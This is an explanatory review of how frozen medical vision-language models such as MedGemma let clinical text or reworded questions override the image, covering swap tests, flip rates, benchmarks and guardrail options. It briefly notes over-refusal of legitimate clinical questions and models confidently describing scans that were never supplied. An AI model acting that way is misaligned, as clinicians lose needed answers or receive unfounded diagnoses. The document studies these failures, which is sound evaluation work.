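# Guardrails and lightweight alignment for frozen medical vision-language models

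## Frozen medical vision-language models and the ways to constrain them

A medical vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text and writes text in reply. A doctor can give it a chest X-ray with the question "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs) and get back a yes or no, or a draft paragraph for the report. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Hospitals and developers often run such a model frozen, meaning that the released weights stay unchanged and local staff adapt the model by writing instructions, examples and patient details into its prompt.

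Frozen medical vision-language models have two weaknesses that matter in a clinic. They can accept a written claim that contradicts the image, and they can change their answer when someone rewords the question. In *When Prompts Mislead*, Park and Park (2026) studied a small frozen model for eye disease. They concluded that prompting alone may not be enough for safe clinical use and suggested lightweight alignment or guardrails instead. Lightweight alignment means steering a model's behaviour with small changes rather than full retraining. A guardrail is a check outside the model that screens inputs or accepts, alters, blocks or refers outputs. Park and Park's case study tested one model on one dataset, so its conclusion needs support from other studies.

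### How an image becomes an answer

MedGemma, a family of open medical models from Google, is a good example because Google has published its architecture. The version with 4 billion weights has two main parts, an image encoder called SigLIP with 400 million weights and a language model called Gemma 3 (*MedGemma Technical Report*, 2025).

First, the encoder takes the picture at 896 by 896 pixels and turns it into 256 tokens, according to Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*. A token is the unit that a language model handles, such as a word or a piece of a word in text. An image token is a list of numbers that summarises part of the picture, here roughly a 56-by-56-pixel square. The language model receives only these tokens, so it can't use any detail lost in the compression.

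A projection then connects the two parts by mapping the encoder's output into the same space as the text. Gemma 3 4B represents each token as a vector of 2,560 numbers (*MedGemma vs GPT-4*, 2025), so the projection produces vectors of that size. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that a poor mapping can attach the features of a medical scan to the wrong clinical concept, leading the model to write something convincing but false.

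From this point on, image and text tokens form one sequence containing the instruction, the image, the clinical history and the question. The language model's 34 layers process the whole sequence, and at each layer the vector for one token can draw on the vectors for others. The design doesn't give the image priority over the text, so the model's training determines how much weight a shadow on the film gets relative to a sentence from last year's report.

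At the end the model computes a score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary, which in MedGemma's case has about 262,000 entries. If $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, the probability that $t$ comes next is

$$p(t \mid x, q) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $x$ is the image and $q$ is the text. The model emits one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. Researchers who study changed answers usually make it take the top-scoring token every time. The same input then gives the same output, and a different answer must come from a different input rather than from chance.

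### The yes/no margin

For a yes/no question, most of what matters happens at the first token of the reply. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tell the model to respond with only "Yes" or "No" and then compute

$$m(x, q) = \log p(\text{"Yes"} \mid x, q) - \log p(\text{"No"} \mid x, q)$$

This is the yes/no margin, $m$. A positive margin means yes and a negative one means no. Both words' probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels, so the margin equals $z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}$, the difference between the two logits. The odds of yes against no are $e^m$, and the probability of yes is $1/(1+e^{-m})$ if only those two answers count. A margin of 0 gives a 50% probability of yes, and a margin of 2 gives about 88%.

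The margin can change even when the answer does not. If rewording a question lowers the margin from 6 to 1, the answer is still yes, but the odds in its favor fall from about 400 to 1 to under 3 to 1. For each pair of wordings, Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore report both whether the sign of the margin changed (a flip) and the absolute difference between the two margins.

The measure needs the model's token probabilities, which a service that returns only text doesn't supply. Without them, a researcher has to classify written replies as yes or no, and some fit neither. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a larger benchmark of reworded chest X-ray questions, had to exclude between 3.2% and 8.7% of responses for this reason, mostly hedges, refusals and digressions. A large margin also doesn't mean that the model is right or that it used the image.

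### Two failures on a chest X-ray

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) deliberately induced the first failure. They asked eight models to classify cases as normal or abnormal using MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays and radiology reports from a Boston hospital. Then they kept each X-ray but replaced the clinical text with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. For example, if an X-ray shows an effusion but the text describes someone with clear lungs, a model that answers "normal" has followed the text. All eight models did this often enough to score below chance. A case in which image and text support different answers is usually called a modality conflict, and the tendency to follow the text is called text dominance.

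The test is harsher than daily practice, where models don't routinely receive another patient's notes. But conflicting text does reach these systems. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) lists retrieved reports, preliminary notes and prior imaging among the material that clinical software now supplies alongside an X-ray. A report describing an effusion that a doctor has since drained would conflict with the current image.

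The second failure can occur without any false statement. Sadanandan and Behzadan gave MedGemma-4B a chest X-ray and asked "Is there pleural effusion?" The margin between yes and no was 8.75, or odds of about 6,300 to 1 for yes. When they asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same film, the margin was −0.625, or odds of nearly 2 to 1 for no. This is an extreme example, taken from a set they built from questions whose answers flipped when reworded. Over an ordinary set of 158 yes/no questions from MIMIC-CXR, the margins for different wordings differed by 1.63 on average. Rewording is the mildest way to shift an answer through the prompt, but a worked example or a user's confident assertion can shift it too. Prompt-conditioned bias is the general term for any such shift when the words carry no valid evidence about the image.

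In both failures, the model answers from the text when it should use the image, but the same fix may not work for both. Sadanandan and Behzadan found in the PSF-Med tests that some models keep their answers steady even when a blank image replaces the X-ray. Such a model looks reliable on a rewording test because it relies on the text instead of the image.

Product documents usually use "safety" to mean that a model refuses harmful requests, which covers neither of these failures. Google tested MedGemma for child endangerment, harassment, violence, hate speech and stereotyping, and found few violations of its policies. It also tested for medical harms, including inaccurate information, so safety testing can partly cover accuracy. But a model can pass every refusal test and still report a clear lung when the X-ray shows an effusion. Li and colleagues make much the same distinction, classing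 hallucination (confident but unsupported output) as mainly a reliability problem, separate from attacks that use crafted prompts to get past a model's refusals. In both X-ray cases, the user asks a legitimate question in good faith and needs a correct answer. Training the model to refuse more would not provide one, and could cause over-refusal, where the model declines legitimate clinical questions.

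### Why clinics leave the weights alone

Park and Park's reason is the amount of computing required. Even running a model takes serious hardware. According to Mint's *Google introduces MedGemma 2* (2026), the larger version of the newest MedGemma needs about 58 GB of memory and the smaller one about 18 GB. Training all the weights takes several times as much memory, because training stores extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. A hospital with one graphics processor may well be able to run a model but not retrain it.

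Sometimes the model's weights are unavailable. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's architecture, size or image encoder. A hospital using such a model sends it an image and a question and receives text.

Each clinic also has a limited number of labelled images from its own scanners and patients, and privacy rules restrict pooling them with other clinics' images. The *MedGemma Technical Report* describes this scarcity as a central difficulty of medical AI and a reason to build models that need less tuning data for each new task. When examples are few, a fully retrained model can easily learn their quirks.

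Changing a model's weights also means testing it again. In *MedGemma*, Golden and Pilgrim (2025) present fixed weights as an advantage because a downloaded model is a snapshot that, unlike a model behind an online interface, will not change unexpectedly. Test results for that snapshot remain valid, but they may not hold once the weights change, and retesting on one dataset can miss most of the loss. In the PSF-Med tests, one set of added weights, spread across all 34 layers of MedGemma-4B, lowered accuracy on questions from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection, only from 88.3% to 84.3%. On PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays from a hospital in Spain, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 40.0%.

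Official upgrades can also improve a model on one task and worsen it on another, so whether an upgrade helps a clinic depends on how the clinic uses the model. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) shows that, compared with the previous version, accuracy at grading diabetic eye disease rose from 64.9% to 76.8%, but the score on SLAKE, a set of questions about radiology images, fell from 72.3 to 59.8.

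Google does not recommend using MedGemma without adaptation. The 1.5 report advises against deployment without clinical fine-tuning, while the earlier model card also accepts prompt engineering, provided that developers validate the result. The Decoder's *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis* reports that, however the model is adapted, the licence requires approval as a medical device before anyone uses the weights for direct diagnosis or treatment.

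### What "frozen" can mean

Researchers use the word for at least three arrangements, and the differences decide which remedies are available.

In the strictest use of a frozen model, only the prompt changes. Park and Park kept every weight in their model fixed and varied only the text and the markings on the image.

"Frozen" is also used more loosely for a model whose original weights stay fixed while the developer trains a small set of new weights beside them, called an adapter. LoRA is the most common kind. The adapter that Sadanandan and Behzadan trained for MedGemma-4B has 4.38 million weights, about 0.1% of the model. Removing it restores the original model exactly, but while it is attached, the system gives different answers from the model that Google released, and earlier test results no longer apply to it.

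"Frozen" can also describe a sealed service, whose users see only its outputs and cannot alter its weights. The vendor can still change the weights at any time, which is nearly the opposite of the stability that Golden and Pilgrim have in mind. Some cases fall in between. In *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models Under Missing Modalities*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) assume a model that nobody may modify but whose internal representations are available along with its predictions.

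The word "frozen" can also cause confusion when it describes only a step in building a new model, regardless of how anyone runs that model afterwards. For example, Google froze MedGemma's image encoder while it trained the language part further to make version 1.5.

### Five places to intervene

Developers can act on a model's behaviour at five points. What they can actually try depends mostly on their access.

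| Where | What the developer does | Access needed | Possible with a sealed service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Rewrites the instructions, question, examples or context | The input | Yes |
| Internal computation at run time | Alters attention, activations or token scores while the model is answering | The running model's internals, or at least its token scores | Rarely |
| Added weights | Trains an adapter beside the original weights | The weights, labelled examples, hardware for training | Only if the vendor offers it |
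| Preference training | Trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer | The weights, answer pairs, hardware for training | Only if the vendor offers it |
| Checks outside the model | Screens inputs; accepts, alters, blocks or refers outputs | Inputs and outputs, sometimes token scores | Yes |

Run-time changes are the least familiar of these. A developer with the model on local hardware can intercept its activations, the numbers it computes on its way to an answer. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan found one internal feature of MedGemma-4B that responds to how a question is framed. Holding that feature fixed while the model ran made its answers more consistent without changing the weights.

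Preference training only partly fits the idea of a frozen model, because it changes the model's behaviour by training weights. It needs far less data and computing than the original training, in which Google used over 33 million medical image-text pairs on MedGemma's encoder alone. The main method, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Preference training also overlaps with adapters, which are added weights that can be trained on such preferences. When a developer uses DPO to train only an adapter, the model is frozen in the looser sense that its original weights do not change.

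Checks outside the model alter it least. Pham Cong and colleagues built one that proposes a corrected prediction and substitutes it only when a score passes a threshold set on separate data. They add that correcting outputs still requires validation and change control. The doctor sees the output of the whole system, which the check changes even though the model stays the same.

### The models and datasets that recur

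Google released three generations of MedGemma in under two years, starting in May 2025. *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) announced the second, a model with 4 billion weights, on January 13, 2026. MedGemma 2 came out in the first days of December 2026. According to Google's *Introducing MedGemma 2*, it builds on Gemma 4 and comes in two sizes, one for servers and one small enough for phones and laptops. The experiments on text dominance and rewording used the first two generations, and it is too early to know whether the third behaves better.

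These small models remain competitive at some kinds of image reading. On one MIMIC-CXR test of five chest conditions, MedGemma 1.5 scored 89.5, while Gemini 3 Pro, Google's much larger general model at the time, scored 85.0. But on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions, MedGemma scored 26.4% and Gemini scored 74.4%.

LLaVA-Med is an older open model that Microsoft researchers adapted from the general-purpose LLaVA for biomedical images. Park and Park tested FundusExpert, a model that interprets photographs of the fundus, the back of the eye. They chose the version with 1 billion weights as typical of what a clinic with little computing power could run, and tested it on BRSET, a public Brazilian collection of fundus photographs. VQA-RAD is a set of questions that clinicians wrote about radiology images, with answers.

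Two of these datasets need some care when the model under test is MedGemma, because its training data included 231,483 examples from MIMIC-CXR and 1,391 from VQA-RAD. Google kept its own test cases separate from the training data, but they still share the hospital, scanners and report style with examples used in training. PadChest does not appear in the published list of training data, so results on it better indicate how MedGemma would perform at a hospital it was not trained on.

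## When the text contradicts the image

### The swap test

Restrepo and colleagues ran their swap test on eight models, using 1,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, half of them normal. Each abnormal X-ray had exactly one of five labels: pleural effusion, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), an enlarged heart, edema (fluid in the lung tissue) or consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material). The models had to say, yes or no, whether each case was abnormal.

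Four of the eight models were general open ones (LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL, Janus-Pro and Llama 3.2), two were generations of MedGemma, and two were large commercial models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered every case in five versions:

1. the X-ray with its own text
2. the X-ray with text from a patient who had the opposite label
3. the text with an X-ray from a patient who had the opposite label
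4. the text alone
5. the X-ray alone

Scores on the third version are easy to misread because the original label still counts as correct, even though it now matches the text and not the X-ray. A high score means that the model ignored the new X-ray.

| Model | X-ray and its own text | Swapped text | Swapped X-ray | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
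| Qwen2-VL | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| MedGemma | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

No model scored above 0.34 with swapped text. MedGemma 1.5 fell from 0.79 to 0.26, doing no better than its predecessor. With the X-ray alone, GPT-5 reached 0.67 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.68, while Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.50, which is chance level.

We can judge the strength of this effect from the text-only scores. Suppose a model ignores the X-ray and works out the right label from the text 83% of the time. Given another patient's text, it will name that patient's label 83% of the time and be marked right on the other 17%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.17 and GPT-5 scored 0.18. The same calculation gives 0.20 for Qwen2-VL, which matches its actual score. So whenever these three models had text, they performed almost exactly as if there were no X-ray. MedGemma is a partial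 exception. It scored 0.28 rather than the 0.19 expected from its text-only score, so the image had some influence.

### Counting the answers that flip

Accuracy is a net figure and can hide changes that cancel out. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, then loses 80 of those and gains 80 others when the input changes, its accuracy stays at 80%. The negative flip rate measures the losses on their own:

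$$\text{NFR} = \frac{\text{cases right at first but wrong after the change}}{\text{cases right at first}}$$

In this example it is 80/800, or 10%.

Restrepo and colleagues give this formula, but their reported rates don't fit it. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.17 after the text swap, so it went from about 830 right answers in 1,000 cases to 170. Even if all 170 were among the original 830, 660 answers must have changed from right to wrong, so the rate should be at least 660/830, or about 0.80. The reported rate is 0.660, which matches 660 divided by all 1,000 cases. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) used that definition for a forerunner of this test. GPT-5's reported 0.619 is too low under either definition. The accuracies don't depend on how the rate is calculated, so they are safer to rely on.

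### Is following the text a mistake?

It's tempting to conclude that the models can't be trusted to look at an X-ray. There are some problems with that inference.

First, the text may have contained the answer. The labels come from CheXpert, which extracts findings from radiology reports. Restrepo and colleagues describe the accompanying text as a radiology report in one place and as the clinical indication and history in another. If the models received the report, their input included the sentences that produced the label. The text-only accuracy of 0.83 suggests this, since a referral note such as "cough, fever" would seldom settle whether the film is abnormal. The labels are also imperfect. When Lee and colleagues built MC-CXR from the same collection, their radiologist overruled the source label in 26 of 240 cases. Errors on that scale make the accuracy figures less reliable, but they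 can't explain a fall from 0.83 to 0.17.

Second, a sensible reader who didn't know about the swap might follow the text too. Gemini 3 Pro was right 83% of the time from text alone and 68% of the time from the X-ray alone. If the two sources disagree and their errors are independent, the odds that the text is the correct one are

$$\frac{0.83/0.17}{0.68/0.32} \approx 2.3 \text{ to } 1$$

Given those odds, siding with the text is the better choice. It counts as an error in the experiment because the image determines the correct answer. Restrepo and colleagues defend this design by arguing that in radiology the image is the primary evidence and the report is someone's interpretation of it. That seems right for a model meant to provide a second reading, because repeating the first reader's report would add no information.

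Third, when an X-ray comes with somebody else's notes, the best reply is to point out that they don't match, which a forced yes or no doesn't allow. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, let ten chatbots, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer freely. In two back-pain cases, the written history contradicted the scan, and the chatbots tended to describe the scan in a way that fitted the history. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that freedom to object isn't enough by itself.

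Another possibility is that the models can't read X-rays, in which case the text had nothing to override. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* by swapping X-rays while giving the models only a short question about one finding, with no report. A perfect reader would change every correct answer when the new X-ray had the opposite label and none when it had the same label. Three open vision-language models (Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma 1.5) changed 48% to 54% of their correct answers in the first case and 22% to 26% in the second, so their answers did track the image, though not very well.

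Both studies tested MedGemma 1.5. When the model had only a question and an image, swapping in an opposite X-ray changed 54% of its correct answers. When it also had clinical text, the same kind of swap lowered its accuracy only from 0.79 to 0.74. The studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the text seems to have displaced image information that the model can use when it has no text. The swap test therefore shows that these models provide almost no independent reading of the image when given relevant text, not that they are blind to it.

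### Old reports about other body parts

Restrepo and colleagues also tested text that should have made no difference. They had GPT-5 write up to five earlier reports for each patient and placed them ahead of the current X-ray and text. The reports covered a brain MRI, an abdominal CT scan, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and an earlier chest X-ray that contradicted the current one.

This material had little effect on the two commercial models. GPT-5 went from 0.86 with no history to 0.84 with five reports, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 0.86 to 0.85. The smaller models' scores fell more. LLaVA-1.5 fell from 0.79 to 0.66 and Janus-Pro from 0.70 to as low as 0.53. MedGemma fell only from 0.84 to 0.80, but its newer version, MedGemma 1.5, fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

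Calling these reports "irrelevant" is slightly inaccurate. If the current X-ray was abnormal, all the added reports were normal, and vice versa, so the history always favored the wrong answer. A radiologist would also want to see an earlier chest X-ray. The experiment can't show whether a model was distracted by a knee report or made the understandable mistake of relying on the old chest report.

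Restrepo and colleagues conclude that models treat all the text they receive as equally informative. That fits LLaVA-1.5 but not GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, which discounted old reports but followed swapped text almost completely. Those two models seem able to judge whether a text is relevant to the question, but they failed to check whether relevant text agreed with the image. In a hospital, filtering out unrelated records would therefore help a small model considerably but a large one very little.

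### One false sentence beside a marked lesion

Park and Park avoided the answer-key problem by writing the misleading text themselves. They gave FundusExpert-1B photographs of the retina from BRSET and asked it to choose between two findings, hemorrhage (bleeding) and drusen (yellow deposits). Each image had exactly one of the two findings, and there were 50 images of each.

They first checked whether the model could see marks on an image. They drew a blue marker on 30 normal photographs and asked whether it was there, what color it was and roughly where it was. The model got the first two right on all 30 images and the location right on 27. The location result is more convincing because they didn't include photographs without a marker, so a model that always reported a blue marker would have passed the first two questions.

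For the main test, they outlined the real lesion on each photograph, using contours from a commercial program made by their employer, VUNO. No expert checked the contours. The outline shows where to look but doesn't name the finding. They then added a sentence such as "Findings are suggestive of drusen", which was either true or false.

| Input | Hemorrhage cases right | Drusen cases right | Overall |
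|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 34% | 82% | 58% |
| With lesion outline | 56% | 94% | 75% |
| With outline and true sentence | 72% | 98% | 85% |
| With outline and false sentence | 26% | 66% | 46% |

Park and Park measure text dominance as the fall from 75% to 46%. It's also worth comparing the two sentences with each other. The true sentence removed 10 of the 25 errors that remained with the outline alone, or 40%. The false sentence cost the model 29 of its 75 correct answers, or 39%. These are net figures from a small sample, but they suggest that the sentence had about the same pull whether it was true or false. (Even wording that made no claim about the patient moved the answers somewhat.)

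The false sentence also had a stronger effect where the model read the image less well. It reduced correct hemorrhage answers by more than half (from 28 to 13) and correct drusen answers by less than a third (from 47 to 33).

This result is milder than the swap test's. A model that always followed the sentence would have scored zero with false text, but FundusExpert scored 46%. With 100 images, each overall percentage has a margin of error of up to 10 points either way, and the 29-point fall is clearly larger than that.

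### More realistic conflicts and newer models

MC-CXR tests contradictions that could plausibly occur in a hospital. For each of 240 chest X-rays, a radiologist confirmed the main finding and chose a plausible but wrong alternative. Lee and colleagues then rewrote the clinical indication, the previous report or a preliminary note to point to the wrong finding, without changing details such as location and severity. They also tried to mislead the models visually, with another patient's X-ray presented as the earlier one or an arrow pointing at the wrong place. The models had to choose one of 12 labels.

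The main measure is the switch-to-wrong rate, which is a negative flip rate computed on the cases that a model got right from the X-ray alone. A second figure gives the share of the switched answers that landed on the planted finding. Averaged over ten models, the results were:

| Added material | Switched to wrong, reliable version | Switched to wrong, misleading version | Misled answers that match the planted finding |
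|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Previous report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Previous X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

The column for reliable material shows that models abandoned nearly a third of their correct answers when they received the patient's genuine indication. Much of the switching is therefore instability. Compared with the reliable rate, the misleading indication added about 14 points, the previous report 33 and the preliminary note 65. The last gap is wider because the reliable note came from the current report and practically contained the answer.

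The final column is better evidence of text dominance. A model that switched answers at random would give the planted finding about 9% of the time. Pooled over all switched answers, models gave the planted finding in 74.6% of cases after misleading text but only 17.6% after misleading images, which mostly led them to other answers. Lee and colleagues caution that they didn't test whether a model could recognise the planted finding in the misleading X-rays, so part of the difference may be because the images gave weaker cues.

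A bigger weakness is that the models chose the right label from the X-ray alone only 8% to 36% of the time, and guessing would give 8%. Some of the correct answers they later abandoned must therefore have been lucky guesses, and one model had only 20 correct answers to begin with. The gap between text and images still remained when Lee and colleagues dropped the weakest models.

Three of the ten models are newer than those in the swap test: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Misleading notes affected them too. In a rerun with the standard instructions, GPT-5.5 gave up 56 of 73 correct answers after reading such a note. But Lee and colleagues ran these models with minimal reasoning effort, so the figure may overstate the problem when the model is allowed to reason first.

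In *Trick-or-Treat*, Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested three still newer models, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on conflicts between two images. They paired 40 real chest X-rays with computer-generated photographs of the patient's skin, hands or face. In the mismatched pairs, the photograph showed something harmless that resembled a sign of the disease on the X-ray, such as ordinary acne in place of chickenpox. When shown only the photograph, the models falsely reported a significant abnormality in 25% to 37.5% of cases. Adding the X-ray raised this to between 45% and 57.5%. For example, GPT-6 Astra correctly described a birthmark when shown the photograph alone, but reported a bruise when also shown an X-ray suggesting injury.

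The sample is small, another AI model did the scoring, and the rise for Gemini 4 Argon, taken by itself, could be chance. But these models changed their description of one image to fit a diagnosis suggested by another image, so part of what looks like text dominance may be a more general tendency to make all the evidence fit one explanation. The result also gives no reason to expect newer models to avoid the problem, although it doesn't measure how GPT-6 or Claude Fable would handle a false report.

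### Answering with no image at all

In an extreme case of relying on text, a model describes an image that nobody supplied. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other leading models on 200 questions about images, with no image attached. On average, the models confidently described visual details over 60% of the time. When the prompt included extra instructions that evaluators often use, most models did so in 90% to 100% of cases. When asked repeatedly to diagnose missing scans, Gemini 3 Pro tended to report serious disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. If an upload fails without an error message, a clinic could receive an urgent diagnosis that isn't based on any image.

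Asadi and colleagues then ran six standard benchmarks, three of them medical, without the images, and four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. The researchers also trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion weights, on the questions and answers of a large chest X-ray benchmark. This model beat every leading vision-language model on held-out questions and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't prove that a model uses the image.

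The 70% to 80% figure isn't corrected for guessing. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes/no questions in this test, so random guessing would score about 50%. A model that normally scores 75% would keep two thirds of its accuracy by guessing. Guessing also affects the proposed remedy, which is to delete every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. That removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. But if three models guess at random among five options, at least one of them will be right on about 49% of questions, so many of the deleted questions may have been good ones.

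Lotfinia and colleagues showed that a model can score highly without an image if every question has the same answer. MedGemma-27B-text, which receives no image, scored 91.8% on questions where the finding was always present, because it nearly always answered yes. Across questions with both answers, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on present and absent findings) was 49.4%, no better than chance. They also found that, without an image, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any question about whether a finding was present, while Qwen3-VL-32B kept answering and reproduced 64% of its earlier correct answers.

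Evaluators should run a text-only baseline alongside any accuracy figure. In the swap test, GPT-5 scored 0.83 both with and without the X-ray. The first score alone would not have shown that removing the image made no difference to accuracy. The baseline also depends on how the tester removes the image. GPT-5.1 mostly did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the question without mentioning the missing image. A baseline that includes such a warning can therefore underestimate how much the model gets from text.

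### Why the text wins

One proposed cause is how the models are trained. Most vision-language models start as language models trained on huge amounts of text, and learn to handle images later. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical argument that this imbalance leads a model to rely on text more than images. Asadi and colleagues similarly suggest that, because training rewards predicting the right next word, it does little to teach the model to use the image when the question already makes that word likely. Both explanations are plausible, but neither team tested whether training on different mixtures of data changes the bias.

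The bias toward text is stronger in some models than in others. Deng and colleagues paired everyday photographs with false descriptions and looked at cases where the image and the text led a model to different answers. In those cases, the smallest of three LLaVA-NeXT models, with 7 billion weights, followed the false text 86% of the time, and the largest, with 34 billion, did so 68% of the time. Claude Sonnet did so 10% of the time. All of these models are old now, but the spread suggests that building on a language model doesn't inevitably lead to text dominance.

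A second explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier tokens as it writes. Restrepo and colleagues (2025) show one example in which attention to the image stayed much the same from word to word while attention to the text shifted, but one example can't establish a cause. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) altered individual attention heads, the small units that carry out this mechanism, and found that some do affect which source the answer follows. Strengthening some heads pushed the answer toward the caption, and strengthening others pushed it toward the image, whichever one the question asked about. Deng and colleagues found that input order matters too, with more text bias when the text came before the image.

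A third explanation is that the model takes in both signals and then chooses badly between them. Hua and colleagues gave four models pictures with false captions and trained simple classifiers (probes) on the models' internal activations. The probes could recover what the picture showed, what the caption claimed and, by the last layers, whether the two agreed, even though the models often answered wrongly. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, found a similar pattern with pictures such as a blue banana. Models encoded the blue about as strongly when they answered "yellow" as when they answered correctly. Whether they answered correctly depended on the gap between the two answers' logits at the final layer. Because these pictures conflicted with the models' general knowledge rather than with a written claim, the study is only indirect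 evidence about how models handle false reports.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer the most useful account, because it makes predictions. They measured how far a text alone and an image alone each moved a model's preference between two answers, then fitted a simple sum:

$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

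Here $s$ is the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's answer. The evidence from the text is $e_T$ and the evidence from the image is $e_V$, which is negative when it favors the image's answer. The coefficients $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ reflect how much weight the model gives each source, and $\pi_0$ is its preference before seeing either. Barua and colleagues fitted the coefficients on inputs where they had degraded at most one source, by blurring the image or scrambling words. The formula then explained 69% to 86% of the variation on inputs where they had degraded both.

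Following the text does not prove that a model has a built-in bias toward text. For example, a model might weight images more heavily, with $\beta_T = 0.6$, $\beta_V = 1$ and no prior preference. If the text evidence is 4 and the image evidence is −2, then $s = 2.4 - 2 = 0.4$, and the model still follows the text. These numbers are made up but realistic. Across four small open models, textual evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as visual evidence, because a text can contain the answer outright while an image needs interpreting. Two of the four models gave more weight to images than to text.

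Apart from one attention example from a chest X-ray, these experiments on mechanism used no medical images. That matters because a blue banana is easy to see, whereas chest X-rays are hard for these models, as the image-only scores in the swap test and MC-CXR show. In Barua and colleagues' terms, the visual evidence is often weak, while a report that says "no effusion" is very strong textual evidence. Text dominance in medicine probably comes from poor perception as well as poor arbitration between image and text. *Mirage Probes* (2026) also gives reason to expect more than one cause. Its experiments on two open models suggest that some ungrounded answers come from the statistics of the text, while others arise because the model behaves as though it had seen something that isn't in the image. Giving the image more weight can correct an answer only if the model read the image correctly. If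 it misread the X-ray and the report was right, the same change would turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

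## How wording, examples and user pressure shift the answer

Most of the misleading text in the tests so far made a false claim about the patient. Models also change their answers when the added text makes no such claim, when someone rewords the question, and when a user insists on a different answer. All three are forms of prompt-conditioned bias, but researchers measure them differently. The same behavior can produce a flip rate of 5% or 18%, depending on how they define the rate.

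### A textbook sentence about one finding

Before adding false statements to the prompt, Park and Park showed FundusExpert-1B retinal photographs with one sentence from a clinical reference, such as a description of drusen as yellow deposits. The sentence didn't indicate which finding the photograph showed. They call this one-shot prompting, a term that usually means giving the model one worked example, but their prompt contained only the description.

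| Text added to the question | Drusen cases right (of 50) | Hemorrhage cases right (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 (82%) | 17 (34%) |
| Description of drusen | 45 (90%) | 11 (22%) |
| Description of hemorrhage | 36 (72%) | 18 (36%) |

Each description made the model name the finding it described more often, but didn't make it better at telling the two findings apart. Accuracy across both findings fell slightly, from 58% with no description to 56% with the drusen sentence and 54% with the hemorrhage sentence. If the sentences had helped by reminding a small model what to look for, accuracy should have risen.

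With fifty cases per finding, a score of 34% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Comparing the same photographs under different prompts reduces this uncertainty, but the fall from 17 to 11 is statistically significant only if no hemorrhage case moved in the other direction. The other three changes would not be significant even then.

Comparing the two descriptions with each other gives a more reliable result. When the description of the wrong finding replaced that of the correct one, the model correctly identified 9 fewer drusen cases and 7 fewer hemorrhage cases, a net loss of 16 out of 100. Chance would rarely produce a net loss that large unless answers changed, in either direction, on more than half the photographs. The direction of the bias is therefore fairly certain for this model, but the size of each separate shift is not. Park and Park didn't test a prompt describing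 both findings, which would have shown whether the bias comes from mentioning only one.

Naming the audience may have a similar effect. *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* (Gökmen, Maden and Zengin, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 Instant on 24 text-only cases that needed urgent care. The model failed to recommend timely urgent evaluation in 10 cases when asked to address a patient, 6 when asked to help a general physician and 3 when asked to help an orthopedic surgeon. Patients are also the least able of the three to notice such an error. The model answered each prompt only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

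### The same question in other words

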